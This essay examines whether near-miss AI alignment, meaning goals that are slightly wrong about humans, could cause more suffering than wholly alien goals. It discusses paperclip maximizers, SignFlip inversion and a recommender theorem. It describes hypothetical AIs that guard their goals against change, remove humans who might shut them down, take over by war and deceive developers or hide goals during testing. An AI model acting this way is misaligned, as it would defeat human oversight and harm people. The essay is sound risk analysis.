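# Does partial progress in AI alignment raise the risk of mass suffering before lowering it?

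## The claim and where it came from

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, want. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI with goals close to human values, but slightly off, could cause far more suffering than an AI with goals that have nothing to do with humans. If they are right, progress in alignment could raise the risk of mass suffering before lowering it.

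Two imaginary AIs illustrate how makers who come much closer to success could cause much more misery. The first is extremely capable, and its only goal is to make paperclips. An exchange on AI risk at Econlib (2016) gives the usual explanation of why people would not survive it: the AI does not hate anyone, but human bodies consist of atoms it could use, and leaving anyone alive would mean fewer paperclips. Everyone dies, so no human is left to suffer. The second AI comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering. Its makers ask it to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are slightly abnormal. The result is a universe of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

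### The basic terms

The contrast depends on distinguishing an AI's goals from its capability, which is how well it can achieve whatever it aims at. Greater capability does not correct a faulty goal. Tomasik expects that an advanced AI would eventually understand what people had meant by "happy", but he doubts that it would care. An alien goal, such as making paperclips, refers to neither humans nor minds. A human-referring goal refers to humans, minds or their experiences, whether or not it gets them right. Full alignment means that the AI's goals match the intended human values without error.

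Full alignment in this sense guarantees only a match with what people want, and people may want bad things or overlook some of the beings that can suffer. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning powerful systems with society's present, flawed values could lock in its moral blind spots.

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds but leaves the AI with a goal that refers to humans but is slightly wrong. In accident safety, the phrase means nearly the opposite. It refers to an incident that hurt nobody but could easily have caused injury or damage if the timing or position had been slightly different. Tomasik also defines a near-miss catastrophe more broadly, to cover people as well as machines. In this definition, one agent tries to convey a goal to another, the goal changes slightly in the process, and the outcome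 is worse than if the first agent had never tried.

His real-world illustration is the hacking of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta received a fake security warning that appeared to come from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it. Charles Delavan, who answered, meant to write that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". He added that Podesta should change his password at once, which amounted to telling the aide to follow the attackers' link. Delavan's answer was only a few letters away from correct, but it did damage that neither a correct answer nor gibberish would have done.

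Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to include both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that this definition groups extinction with futures full of suffering, which many value systems rank as worse. Sotala and Gloor (2017) make the same point by analogy. People commonly think that some fates are worse than death for an individual, and a civilization might likewise survive in conditions where most of its members suffer enormously for most of their lives. To show how many minds could be affected, Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions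 of galaxies.

The center's September 2016 text introduced the name "suffering risk", or s-risk, for this danger, though a footnote credits Tomasik with having essentially coined the term in 2013. The text first defined s-risks by absolute scale, as risks of suffering in the astronomical quantities that space colonization would make possible. The revised version, last edited in August 2019, defines them as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that human action can influence.

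Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the center at the time, has since explained that he and his colleagues changed the wording because it made it harder to coordinate with people who care about the long-term future but do not put suffering first. The old wording covered some risks too small, relative to others, to be a priority even for someone who cared mainly about suffering, and this risked making s-risks in general look unimportant. It also covered a galaxy-wide utopia in which people have occasional headaches. Calling such a future an s-risk seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the whole future, which Gloor and his colleagues never intended and readers had found off-putting.

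The revision makes s-risk relative to how much suffering we already expect. The center's text gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. It counts this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, since the future as a whole may still be very good. Under the revised wording, the event might not be an s-risk if we already expected 10³⁰ equally unhappy beings, because another 10²⁵ would add very little to the total. Probability also matters, because expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its likelihood. An improbable catastrophe can therefore still be an s-risk if it is severe enough.

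Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Its adherents differ on how strong that priority should be. The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses this difference as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, which is how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. The center compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets lead to something close to utopia, many to great happiness along with serious suffering, and some to unprecedented suffering. The tickets are less worth buying for people who require more happiness to make up for each unit of suffering.

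Writers with such views developed much of the argument about near misses, and they have the strongest reason to care about it. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) worries mainly about a powerful and morally indifferent system that turns the resources of galaxies into suffering, among other things. He says that human extinction is not the main reason to worry about AI from this perspective.

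### How the idea developed

The idea is older than its present name. By May 2012, a post titled *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* had appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", then the usual term for an AI that is reliably good for humanity. The post argued that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never tried to make them friendly. In one of its examples, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes that mankind should be put down like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that keeps people blissfully happy until it kills them. In another, an AI cuts a person's brain apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of the two hemispheres.

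These cases are horrible, but suffering is not what they have in common. The post also differed from later versions in that its author doubted that an AI indifferent to humans would exterminate them at all. A reader then restated the argument in nearly its present form, saying that as designs approach friendly AI, they become potentially much worse than random AIs "that just kill us". The reader argued that human error, from coding mistakes to bad decisions under stress, makes it all but certain that people will build either a bad random AI or a monstrous almost-friendly one, so it is not obvious that pushing toward friendly AI helps mankind. Another reader did not dispute the danger of near misses, but answered that humans are too unintelligent and unreliable to get that close and are far more likely to build an AI that merely kills everyone.

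The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of friendly AI, also knew of the problem. In an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI named it among the open strategic questions. He asked how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and how much effort it would take to get past them, beyond the effort needed to build any general AI. He thought the answers would come from trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

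Tomasik's essay refers readers to David Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses. By the middle of 2016, Tomasik had also raised the related question of whether a human-inspired AI or a rogue AI would cause more suffering. He discusses it in a section of his Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, and Gloor's June 2016 report links to that section.

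In the same report, Gloor sorted bad outcomes, including near misses, by how the AI got its goals. Sometimes the makers install exactly the goals they wanted, but those goals are bad, such as punishing members of an outgroup. Sometimes the AI ends up with goals that nobody intended. In a near miss, people who know the risks try to get things right and make a mistake. His leading example, "miserable creatures", is an AI whose goal describes sentient or human-like beings and the conditions that are supposed to be good for them. Because of a programming error or an unforeseen loophole, the conditions are bad. The AI is a maximizer, so it fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings.

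Gloor wrote that near misses "may be worse" than uncontrolled AI in how much suffering they cause. He concluded that safety researchers should first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that further progress would be unlikely to lead to them. This advice assumes that general progress in AI safety can make near misses more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, treated the matter as an engineering problem in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. The entry is undated, but Gloor referred to it as recent in 2018. Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for fates worse than death, meaning any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He holds that most simple goals lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills humanity. To do worse, an AI must want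 or single out particular states of very low value, which are a much smaller target. But an AI with a full representation of human values already contains the information needed to find those states, and it would seek them if an error inverted its goal. Yudkowsky concludes that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that would produce such an outcome, not that they should give up on alignment.

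Gloor returned to near misses in 2018, in a long discussion of which causes people who prioritize preventing bad outcomes should support. He pointed out that alignment work raises the chance of complete success and also shifts failures from goals very far from human values to goals close to them. He coined the term "aligned-ish AI" for the outcomes that this work makes more likely, which include both very good and very bad futures. He still judged the work to be probably positive.

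Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering also bears no date, but it mentions events of 2017 and 2018, so it cannot predate them. It directly relates near-miss risk to the amount of alignment research, using a curve that starts near zero, rises to a maximum and falls back to zero. Tomasik notes that the curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than the alternatives.

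### The argument in five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI with an alien goal leads to human extinction, with little suffering.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong human-referring goal can lead to far more suffering.
3. A fully aligned AI leads to little suffering.
4. Alignment work moves probability from the first case to the third by way of the second: it makes alien goals less likely, at first mainly in favour of slightly wrong human-referring goals and later in favour of full alignment.
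5. Present AI development is, or may be, on the rising part of this path, where further alignment work still adds to the chance of a near miss.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how much suffering would follow if a powerful AI had a goal of a certain kind. Premise 4 is about how research changes the chances of each kind of goal, and premise 5 is about the present situation. None of the five is a moral judgement. Someone who cares about happiness as much as suffering can accept them all and still favour alignment work, because full alignment might also lead to an enormously good future.

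The first four premises yield the general claim that the risk of mass suffering can rise before it falls, but they leave open whether to expect a rise now. Someone could accept the general claim and think that AI development has already passed the peak, in which case more alignment work would lower the risk. The fifth premise makes the argument a warning about current research.

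## Goals that ignore humans: extinction, and how much suffering

The argument's first premise is that an AI with an alien goal would cause human extinction with little suffering. The case for extinction is fairly strong if the AI is powerful enough, but the claim about suffering is much less certain.

### From indifference to extinction

Whatever an AI is trying to maximize, it can get more of it with more energy, raw material and computing power. It also needs to keep running and to keep its goal. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that an AI evaluates every plan by its current goal, including any plan to change itself, so it will tend to make sure that its later versions and successors have the same goal. For example, an AI trying to maximize paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed to staples.

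Humans are an obstacle to an AI whose goal ignores them. We use land and fuel, our bodies contain usable atoms, and we might switch the AI off, rewrite its goal or build a rival. Because the AI places no value on human lives, it would remove people if doing so took little effort and helped its goal even slightly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compares this to how humans, as the most intelligent animal, dominate other animals whenever interests conflict.

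The argument depends on how powerful the AI is. If other AIs and human governments are about as strong, an attempt to seize control is risky, and an AI might get more paperclips by trading and obeying the law. Extinction follows much more clearly if the AI can take what it wants with little risk of defeat. DiGiovanni describes a similar threshold, at which an AI can beat its competitors and stop humans from interfering with its goals. He thinks such an AI could determine the course of the future for a very long time.

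### Whether suffering minds would appear at all

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues briefly that an AI optimizing for something random, such as paperclips or an all-white field of view, would almost certainly produce no suffering, and no pleasure either. His reason is that very few of the possible arrangements of matter produce a mind that suffers. He compares this outcome to a dart that misses the board and scores zero. His one exception is the AI itself, which might have experiences.

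Some biological evidence supports the idea that suffering requires a specific arrangement. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding argues against the view that suffering is nearly everywhere in nature, noting that researchers increasingly understand it as a complex phenomenon associated with particular genes and neural structures. Some people are born unable to suffer, and everyone else has moments without noticeable pain. If a working human brain can be free of suffering, complexity alone is unlikely to make an arbitrary machine suffer.

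But an AI does not arrange matter at random. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would build a great many computers to do its calculations, even though computers are also very specific arrangements of matter and are not part of its goal. Byrnes's argument gives good reason to think that such an AI would not create suffering minds by accident or for their own sake, but it does not rule out the AI creating them as tools.

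An indifferent AI would also have no reason to avoid causing suffering. Tomasik writes on the website Reducing Suffering that a paperclip-making AI would have "no intrinsic inhibitions" against simulating people and animals in unbearable pain if that were part of a useful computation. In 2018, Gloor similarly expected an AI without concern for suffering to create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly.

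Factory farming shows how much suffering people can cause without wanting to. According to DiGiovanni, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss the argument that people who harm animals for food are mostly lazy, not cruel. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from farmed animals, the desire for efficiency could end factory farming. An indifferent AI would likewise use suffering minds only where they were the most efficient way to get something done.

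### Workers and subprocesses

An AI that spreads through space would need a lot of work done, and some of the systems doing that work might suffer. These are often called "suffering subroutines". In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions that performs one task as a unit. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* uses the programming term more broadly, for any part of a larger system that might have experiences, such as a mining robot or a program that supervises other programs.

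Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI might build pain into its workers to guide their behaviour, as pain does in animals. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that we should consider at least all vertebrates capable of pain. Since evolution arrived at pain, it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. The AI would not necessarily sympathize with its workers either. The reasons humans evolved empathy for one another may not apply to a single AI that controls everything and depends on nobody's cooperation.

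The workers might also have little happiness to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on a hypothesis by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. She suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions such as joy prompt open-ended activities, such as play, that build up a creature's physical, intellectual and social resources. An AI running a centrally controlled economy would want workers that respond to trouble in fixed ways, and it might see little benefit in letting them build up such resources. The result could be a vast population that often feels something like fear and rarely feels joy.

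This route to suffering assumes that pain is the most efficient way to control a worker. The fact that evolution produced pain is weak evidence for this, because evolution can only modify what already exists, one step at a time. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this point about intelligence, saying it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if evolution had found the most efficient design, and the same doubt applies to pain. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that are motivated by different degrees of bliss and never need to suffer.

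An indifferent AI would not choose a painless design just because it was possible. DiGiovanni thinks forced digital labour is unlikely to cause mass suffering if painless minds are very easy to build. That is true of agents that care at least a little about suffering, since they would accept a small loss of efficiency to avoid it. An AI that did not care at all would reject a painless design that was even slightly slower or used slightly more resources.

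The route also assumes that such workers can suffer, which Sotala and Gloor call a major uncertainty. The simpler suffering systems can be, the more likely an indifferent AI is to build them in large numbers. If suffering requires something more demanding, such as a particular kind of self-model, there may be few such systems. Vinding's biological evidence favours the more demanding view, but it comes from brains and does not settle what a computer could feel. Even if some subroutines do suffer, Tomasik sees problems in deciding where one ends and the next begins, and in adding up their welfare.

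### Simulated minds

An AI might also create minds to study them. In 2014 Bostrom described an AI that runs simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology and society, and then destroys them. He calls harm of this kind "mindcrime". An AI with an alien goal would find such simulations most useful while people could still resist it. Once they were dead, it would have less reason to predict human behavior.

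An AI whose goals ignore humans might still seek information about life elsewhere. DiGiovanni suggests that a spacefaring power could simulate the evolution of different kinds of life to learn what other civilizations might be like and avoid harmful encounters with them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might use such simulations to locate the "Great Filter", a hypothetical barrier that would explain why we see no other civilizations. An accurate rerun of evolution would include countless animals dying of hunger, disease and predation. Preventing their suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate.

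This would cause suffering only if computer simulations can be conscious, which philosophers dispute, and if the AI needs a simulation detailed enough to include conscious minds. Just as weather forecasters do not model every molecule of air, an AI that understood evolution well might be able to leave out the inner lives of animals.

Gloor replies that the possible scale makes even a small chance important. He says that a credence of 5 percent or less in artificial sentience would already add a great deal to the expected severity of the risk. A rough calculation shows why even a tiny share of an AI's resources could matter. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so an AI that used a millionth of that capacity for simulations could run 10¹⁹ minds. With a 5 percent chance that they are sentient, the expected number of sentient minds is 5 × 10¹⁷, or about sixty million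 times the number of people alive today. The millionth is an arbitrary choice, and the total includes minds that do not suffer.

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would probably devote only a small share of its resources to workers and simulations, because they are only a means to that goal. Computing power used to simulate animals is not available for making paperclips, so the AI should stop simulating once it would learn too little to make up for the lost production. An AI whose goal was to create as many minds as possible would have no such reason to stop.

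### Conflict, and the AI's own experience

Several AIs with different goals might fight over the future. DiGiovanni warns that if they fail to reach a compromise, they may deliberately cause harm as a tactic, even if none of them wants harm for its own sake. They could fail even though an agreement would leave all of them better off. People also go to war in this situation, and DiGiovanni expects the known causes of such wars to apply to AIs.

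Threatening to cause suffering only works against someone who cares about suffering. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, neither gains anything by threatening to torture people. They would threaten each other's factories instead. Threats of suffering become useful against living humans, a compassionate alien civilization or an AI aligned with human values. If the only agents are AIs with goals unrelated to human values, a conflict between them is more likely to cause suffering as a by-product than through threats.

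Gloor thinks a future with several competing AIs might be especially likely to contain many sentient subprocesses. Each AI would constantly have to model its rivals and react to changes under time pressure, and abilities like these may be connected with sentience. This argument is speculative, and it depends on which systems can suffer, which is uncertain.

The exception that Byrnes allows is the AI itself, which could suffer if it has experiences and some of them are bad. An AI that has defeated every opponent and is making all the paperclips it wants might be content, if it feels anything. But Tomasik notes that welfare at high and low levels of a system can diverge, so a contented AI could still have parts that suffer.

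Gloor thought that a future controlled by non-compassionate goals would, in expectation, contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering, simply because it would contain an astronomical amount of goal-directed activity. He concluded that we cannot confidently expect such a future to contain neither. This is a claim about the average over possible futures, so most of those futures could still contain no suffering. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of no suffering and a 5 percent chance of an astronomical amount. A prediction of no suffering would probably be right, but the expected amount would still be enormous.

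Byrnes's "almost definitely" therefore does not make the risk negligible. The remaining probability would have to be extremely small, and the evidence on consciousness does not justify that much confidence. Gloor's view, however, does not include an estimate of how much suffering to expect.

An AI with an alien goal could also end some suffering. If it took Earth apart for materials, it would destroy factory farms and the habitats of wild animals. If it reached other planets where animals suffer, it would presumably do the same there. Whether this outweighs the suffering the AI creates depends on how common such planets are and how many suffering minds it finds useful.

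### During the takeover and after it

The end of humanity could itself be horrific. People might die in a long war, in a famine or under the control of machines that had some temporary use for them. But the number of people and animals on Earth and the length of the takeover would limit the amount of suffering. What the AI builds afterwards could fill many galaxies for billions of years, so suffering during the takeover, however terrible, might not be a large part of the total.

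*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a weaker misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would generally cause more suffering during and after its takeover than a more capable one. The post assumes that the AI will eventually defeat humanity. A very capable AI might kill everyone within hours or days, while a weaker one would have to fight a long war with crude methods.

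A weaker AI might also keep people alive because it could not yet replace them. The post compares this to how humans treat animals. We farm animals because we cannot yet make everything we get from them as cheaply in other ways. We also breed dogs into shapes that cause them chronic pain, although a far more capable civilization might satisfy the same desire for companionship without real dogs. An AI might use people as workers, or as parts of systems it did not yet know how to build without them.

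According to the post, the risk of suffering first rises and then falls as AIs become more capable. An AI too weak to defeat humanity cannot cause the suffering of a successful takeover. A somewhat stronger one poses the greatest risk of suffering because it can win, but only slowly and while still relying on humans. A much stronger one can win quickly and do without them. The post therefore concludes that delaying an alignment failure until AIs are more capable would be valuable even if the failure still happened.

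This differs from the claim that partial alignment raises the risk of suffering. The post compares misaligned AIs of different capability, while the near-miss argument compares AIs that are all powerful enough to control the future but whose goals match the intended ones to different degrees. Either claim could be true without the other. For instance, a weak paperclip maker might cause more suffering than a strong one even if near misses were no worse than paperclip makers.

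The post does include one kind of near miss, an AI with distorted preferences about something like humans. It suggests that a weaker AI would have to satisfy those preferences with actual humans, while a stronger one could build substitutes. The post concedes in a footnote that the substitutes might suffer too, if they were sentient. That would weaken its case for the stronger AI, which might produce them in enormous numbers. An AI with an alien goal has no such preferences, so only the post's other two reasons, the long war and the temporary usefulness of humans, apply to it.

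An exchange under the post shows a problem with its claim about total suffering. A commenter objects that the argument fails for an AI whose goal is to make humans suffer. The reply is that a weak AI of this kind would eventually become a strong one, so the transition would be almost negligible and total suffering would be nearly the same either way. But a weak paperclip maker would also tend to become stronger, and if it then created astronomical numbers of suffering workers, its early wars would add little to the total. The post's argument is most persuasive when applied to the suffering of people alive during the takeover, or to futures in which little suffering follows it.

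The post also does not show that more capable AI is safer overall. It assumes that misalignment has already happened and that the AI wins, so it leaves out how capability affects the risk of misalignment. It accepts that a weaker AI might fail and so warn humanity in time to prevent a worse attempt, but it does not estimate how likely people are to use such a warning well. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes general agreement that the risks of misalignment grow with capability. One reason it gives is that AIs with more powerful reasoning that humans cannot inspect are more likely to deceive their developers and work against them.

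### The level from which a rise would start

The first premise therefore needs qualifying. A powerful AI with an alien goal would probably cause human extinction. It would have no reason to create suffering for its own sake, but it might still create a great deal as a by-product.

Tomasik's curve starts near zero because it shows only near-miss risk. Total suffering risk starts higher because it also includes suffering in the workers, simulations and conflicts that an AI with an alien goal might produce. Partial alignment raises the total only if it adds more suffering through near misses than any suffering it prevents by making alien goals less likely.

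Partial alignment could prevent some of the worst suffering. Tomasik suggests that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind might still have learned enough about human values to avoid creating minds in extreme agony. An AI that only maximized paperclips would lack that restraint. A future full of depressed and anxious minds could therefore contain less of the most intense suffering than one full of paperclips, even if many more minds suffered.

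## Slightly wrong goals about humans and minds

The argument's second premise is that a slightly wrong goal about humans can lead to far more suffering than an alien goal, such as making paperclips. Some errors support this premise much better than others. An AI that had human values exactly backwards would create whatever people hate most. One that tried to create happy minds but misunderstood happiness could cause milder suffering, though in far more minds than an alien goal would. One that kept people alive and ignored everything else they need might make them miserable, or it might keep them unconscious.

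### A goal with the wrong sign

Tomasik gives the most extreme example, which he calls SignFlip, on Reducing Suffering. An AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, which scores each possible future higher the more people would value it. Its makers tell it to maximize V, but a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from space, hits the computer and flips a sign. The AI now maximizes −V, so it aims for the future people would value least. Tomasik expects it to spread through every galaxy it can reach and fill them with intense torment and death. No other near miss would cause suffering as intense or as widespread, because this AI would be trying to make things as bad as possible.

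SignFlip requires a very nearly aligned AI, whose goal accurately captures what people find bad, including what they find worse than death. An inverted paperclip maximizer would only prevent paperclips, and most futures would contain very few anyway. Tomasik makes a similar point about moral theories. Classical utilitarianism counts both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarianism gives priority to suffering. Both have the same worst outcome, so inverting either would be equally terrible. A theory that counted only happiness would be safer to invert, because the resulting AI would prevent happiness but have no reason to cause suffering.

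A reader of Yudkowsky's Arbital entry doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. The reader argues that to find out how much someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. If this is right, any AI that learns human values well will also have the information needed for an inverted goal.

More accurate values would then make an inversion worse. If campaigners persuaded humanity to care about insects, and the AI learned this too, an inverted AI would torment ants and cockroaches as well as people. Tomasik supposes, as a rough calculation, that the future would normally contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. SignFlip would cause the maximum, which is a million times as much suffering as values that oppose it could prevent. On these figures, such values would do more harm than good if they created a chance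 of SignFlip greater than one in a million. Tomasik made up the figure for illustration, and he does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that maximizes V, a measure of everything people care about, is dangerously close in design to one that maximizes −V. The two lead to opposite futures, but their designs differ by only a minus sign. Once the makers have specified V, they have also done nearly all the work of building the inverted AI. An error in a paperclip maximizer is far less likely to have the same effect, because it would have to add a detailed account of human misery.

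But closeness does not make the error likely. Yudkowsky points out that a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, yet people don't worry much about this and just build calculators that avoid the error. He thinks designers can do no more than this to avoid ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. He treats inverted goals differently because they are much worse and, since few designs lead to them, much easier to avoid. He also accepts that an error would need further bad luck to produce inverted goals.

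Tomasik suggests that error-correcting memory could protect the sign of an AI's goal from cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, recalling college physics problems he got right except for a minus sign. Such a mistake reversed the reward in a 2019 language-model experiment. But Tomasik thinks that sanity checks, or having independent teams each specify the goal, could reduce this risk too. He calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

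A complete inversion should also be easy to notice during development, because an AI that pursued the opposite of every human value would fail the simplest test unless it was already clever enough to hide its goal. An AI that was already powerful would have strong reasons to prevent such a flip, since by its original values almost nothing could be worse than becoming an AI that minimizes V. It could store several copies of its goal and compare them regularly.

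A goal with one wrong part would be harder to catch. Suppose the makers want an AI to maximize happiness minus suffering, but a mistake makes it maximize happiness plus suffering. It might make people happy in early tests, so its makers might not notice that it also valued suffering. Tomasik worries about errors that resemble SignFlip but are more realistic, and he thinks they could be devastating enough to matter even if they are very unlikely.

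All these cases assume the AI has an explicit goal that a small error can reverse. Tomasik also assumes, for the sake of the example, that humanity has a single coherent utility function. If an AI's values consisted of many separate learned habits, one minus sign could not invert them all. A full inversion therefore requires an unusually accurate goal, stored in an unusually simple way, and the failure of every check.

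### A wrong idea of a happy mind

Tomasik calls the universe of depressed and anxious minds MisconfiguredMinds. He expects suffering there to be far less dense than in SignFlip because it is incidental. The AI would produce pain only where its description of happiness failed to rule it out, whereas an AI whose goal was suffering would design every mind to feel as much pain as possible.

Total suffering could still be enormous because this AI creates minds for their own sake, not as tools, and so could create a great many. At 10²⁵ minds per star, one miserable mind in a thousand would mean 10²² miserable minds. If a paperclip maximizer used a millionth of the star's capacity to run minds, it would run 10¹⁹, a thousand times fewer, even if all of them suffered. Both fractions are arbitrary, and the paperclip maximizer's workers might suffer more intensely, but the example shows how a small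 flaw in a goal about minds could cause more suffering than complete indifference to them.

Choosing smaller minds could raise the number further. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power for one simulated human might be enough for 28 simulated cows. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's would count the cows' misery as nearly three times as bad as the human's. Other digital minds might need even less computing power. Teaching the AI to value animals and digital minds might therefore make this failure worse, although Tomasik offers this only as a possibility.

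MisconfiguredMinds requires an AI that understands sentience well enough to create minds that feel something, but misunderstands what makes them feel good. If it got sentience wrong too, it might fill the universe with systems that feel nothing. Tomasik suggests that in many near misses, the AI might have a distorted version of the human understanding of sentience and so create vastly less of it than a fully aligned AI would. That would be a huge loss to anyone hoping for a universe of happy minds, but it could mean much less suffering.

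The mistake about happiness would also have to lead to misery rather than dull or neutral experience. Mental illness shows that a mind can think, remember and act while deeply unhappy, but we can't infer from this how common such minds are among the designs an AI might choose. In 2018 Gloor described a milder version, in which the AI creates as many minds as it can under conditions that do not reliably make them happy. Some might suffer, or all might suffer some of the time.

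Rather than choose a design at random, however, an AI would look for the one that best fits its description and uses the fewest resources. It would then copy that design. If the design were a happy mind, the mistake might do little harm. But if a miserable mind fitted the description equally well and took slightly fewer resources to run, the AI would choose that one and copy it throughout its territory. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on a small difference in efficiency that nobody had thought to check.

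Finally, the AI must have the goal of creating minds. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians would avoid this risk best because they would not try to fill the universe with happy minds. An AI with a limited task, such as finding a cure for a disease, would not have this goal either.

### A missing value

An AI might also have some human values but lack others. *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, a forum post, argues that such an AI would care enough about people to keep them around, but not enough to let them flourish. Shard theory is the hypothesis that an agent learns many separate values, or "shards", which bargain over what it does. If some of an AI's shards are human-like, people might get partial alignment without working for it. The post argues that this is worrying because full alignment would still take work.

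The argument is that if humans are still around, most of the things an AI could do to them are bad. In the comments, the author imagines an AI that prevents deaths, makes diamonds and seeks power, but does not care whether anyone is happy. It discovers that it can make more diamonds and gain more power by cutting off everyone's arms and legs. This also prevents some deaths, since people without limbs get into fewer fights and cannot jump off bridges. The plan serves all three goals, so the AI carries it out.

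The post also gives the example of children who refuse to let their dying parents die and instead send them to miserable institutions. These children care about their parents, but not enough to put them ahead of work or relaxation.

One commenter asks how people would suffer if an advanced AI could easily abolish hunger and disease. The AI in the example would abolish them only where they threatened someone's life. Another commenter suggests that many of the human cases are failures of reasoning, which a smarter agent would avoid. But the post's author had already argued that an agent that discovers a conflict between its principles and its actions might either stop doing the harmful thing or decide that it does not care about the harm in this case.

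A bigger problem is that the AI would choose the plan that best served its goal, not one at random, and in the example that may not be amputation. Unconscious people cannot fight or jump off bridges either, and they need less space and supervision. If the AI wanted only to keep people alive, it could sedate them and store them somewhere safe, and nobody would suffer. For people to suffer, the AI would probably also have to want them awake, perhaps because its idea of a living person includes thinking and feeling. It would then need to have more of our values than the example gives it, but still not care how people feel.

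If the AI kept only the present population alive, far fewer people would suffer than in MisconfiguredMinds. Eight billion people suffering for a billion years would add up to 8 × 10¹⁸ years of suffering. The 10²⁵ suffering minds that a single star could support would together experience more than that in half a minute. The outcome would still be horrific for everyone kept alive, but it would approach the scale of MisconfiguredMinds only if the AI also wanted vast numbers of new people.

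### A theorem about neglected values

The diamond example assumes that an AI will take resources away from anything its goal leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about when this must make people worse off. In their model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers. Each number measures an attribute, which is something a person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises.

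Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. A constraint function, C, represents these limits. It also rises with each attribute, and a state s is possible only if C(s) is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot changes the world to do as well as possible on those J.

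If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is the hardest of the four to measure, and the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. Starting scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 make the arithmetic easy to follow:

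| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the designers' utility rises with the system's score. After the midpoint, their utility falls while the system's score keeps rising. The last step adds only 0.14 to the system's score but takes 2 points away from diversity and well-being. The damage then stops because, in this example, lowering a score below zero would free no more resources.

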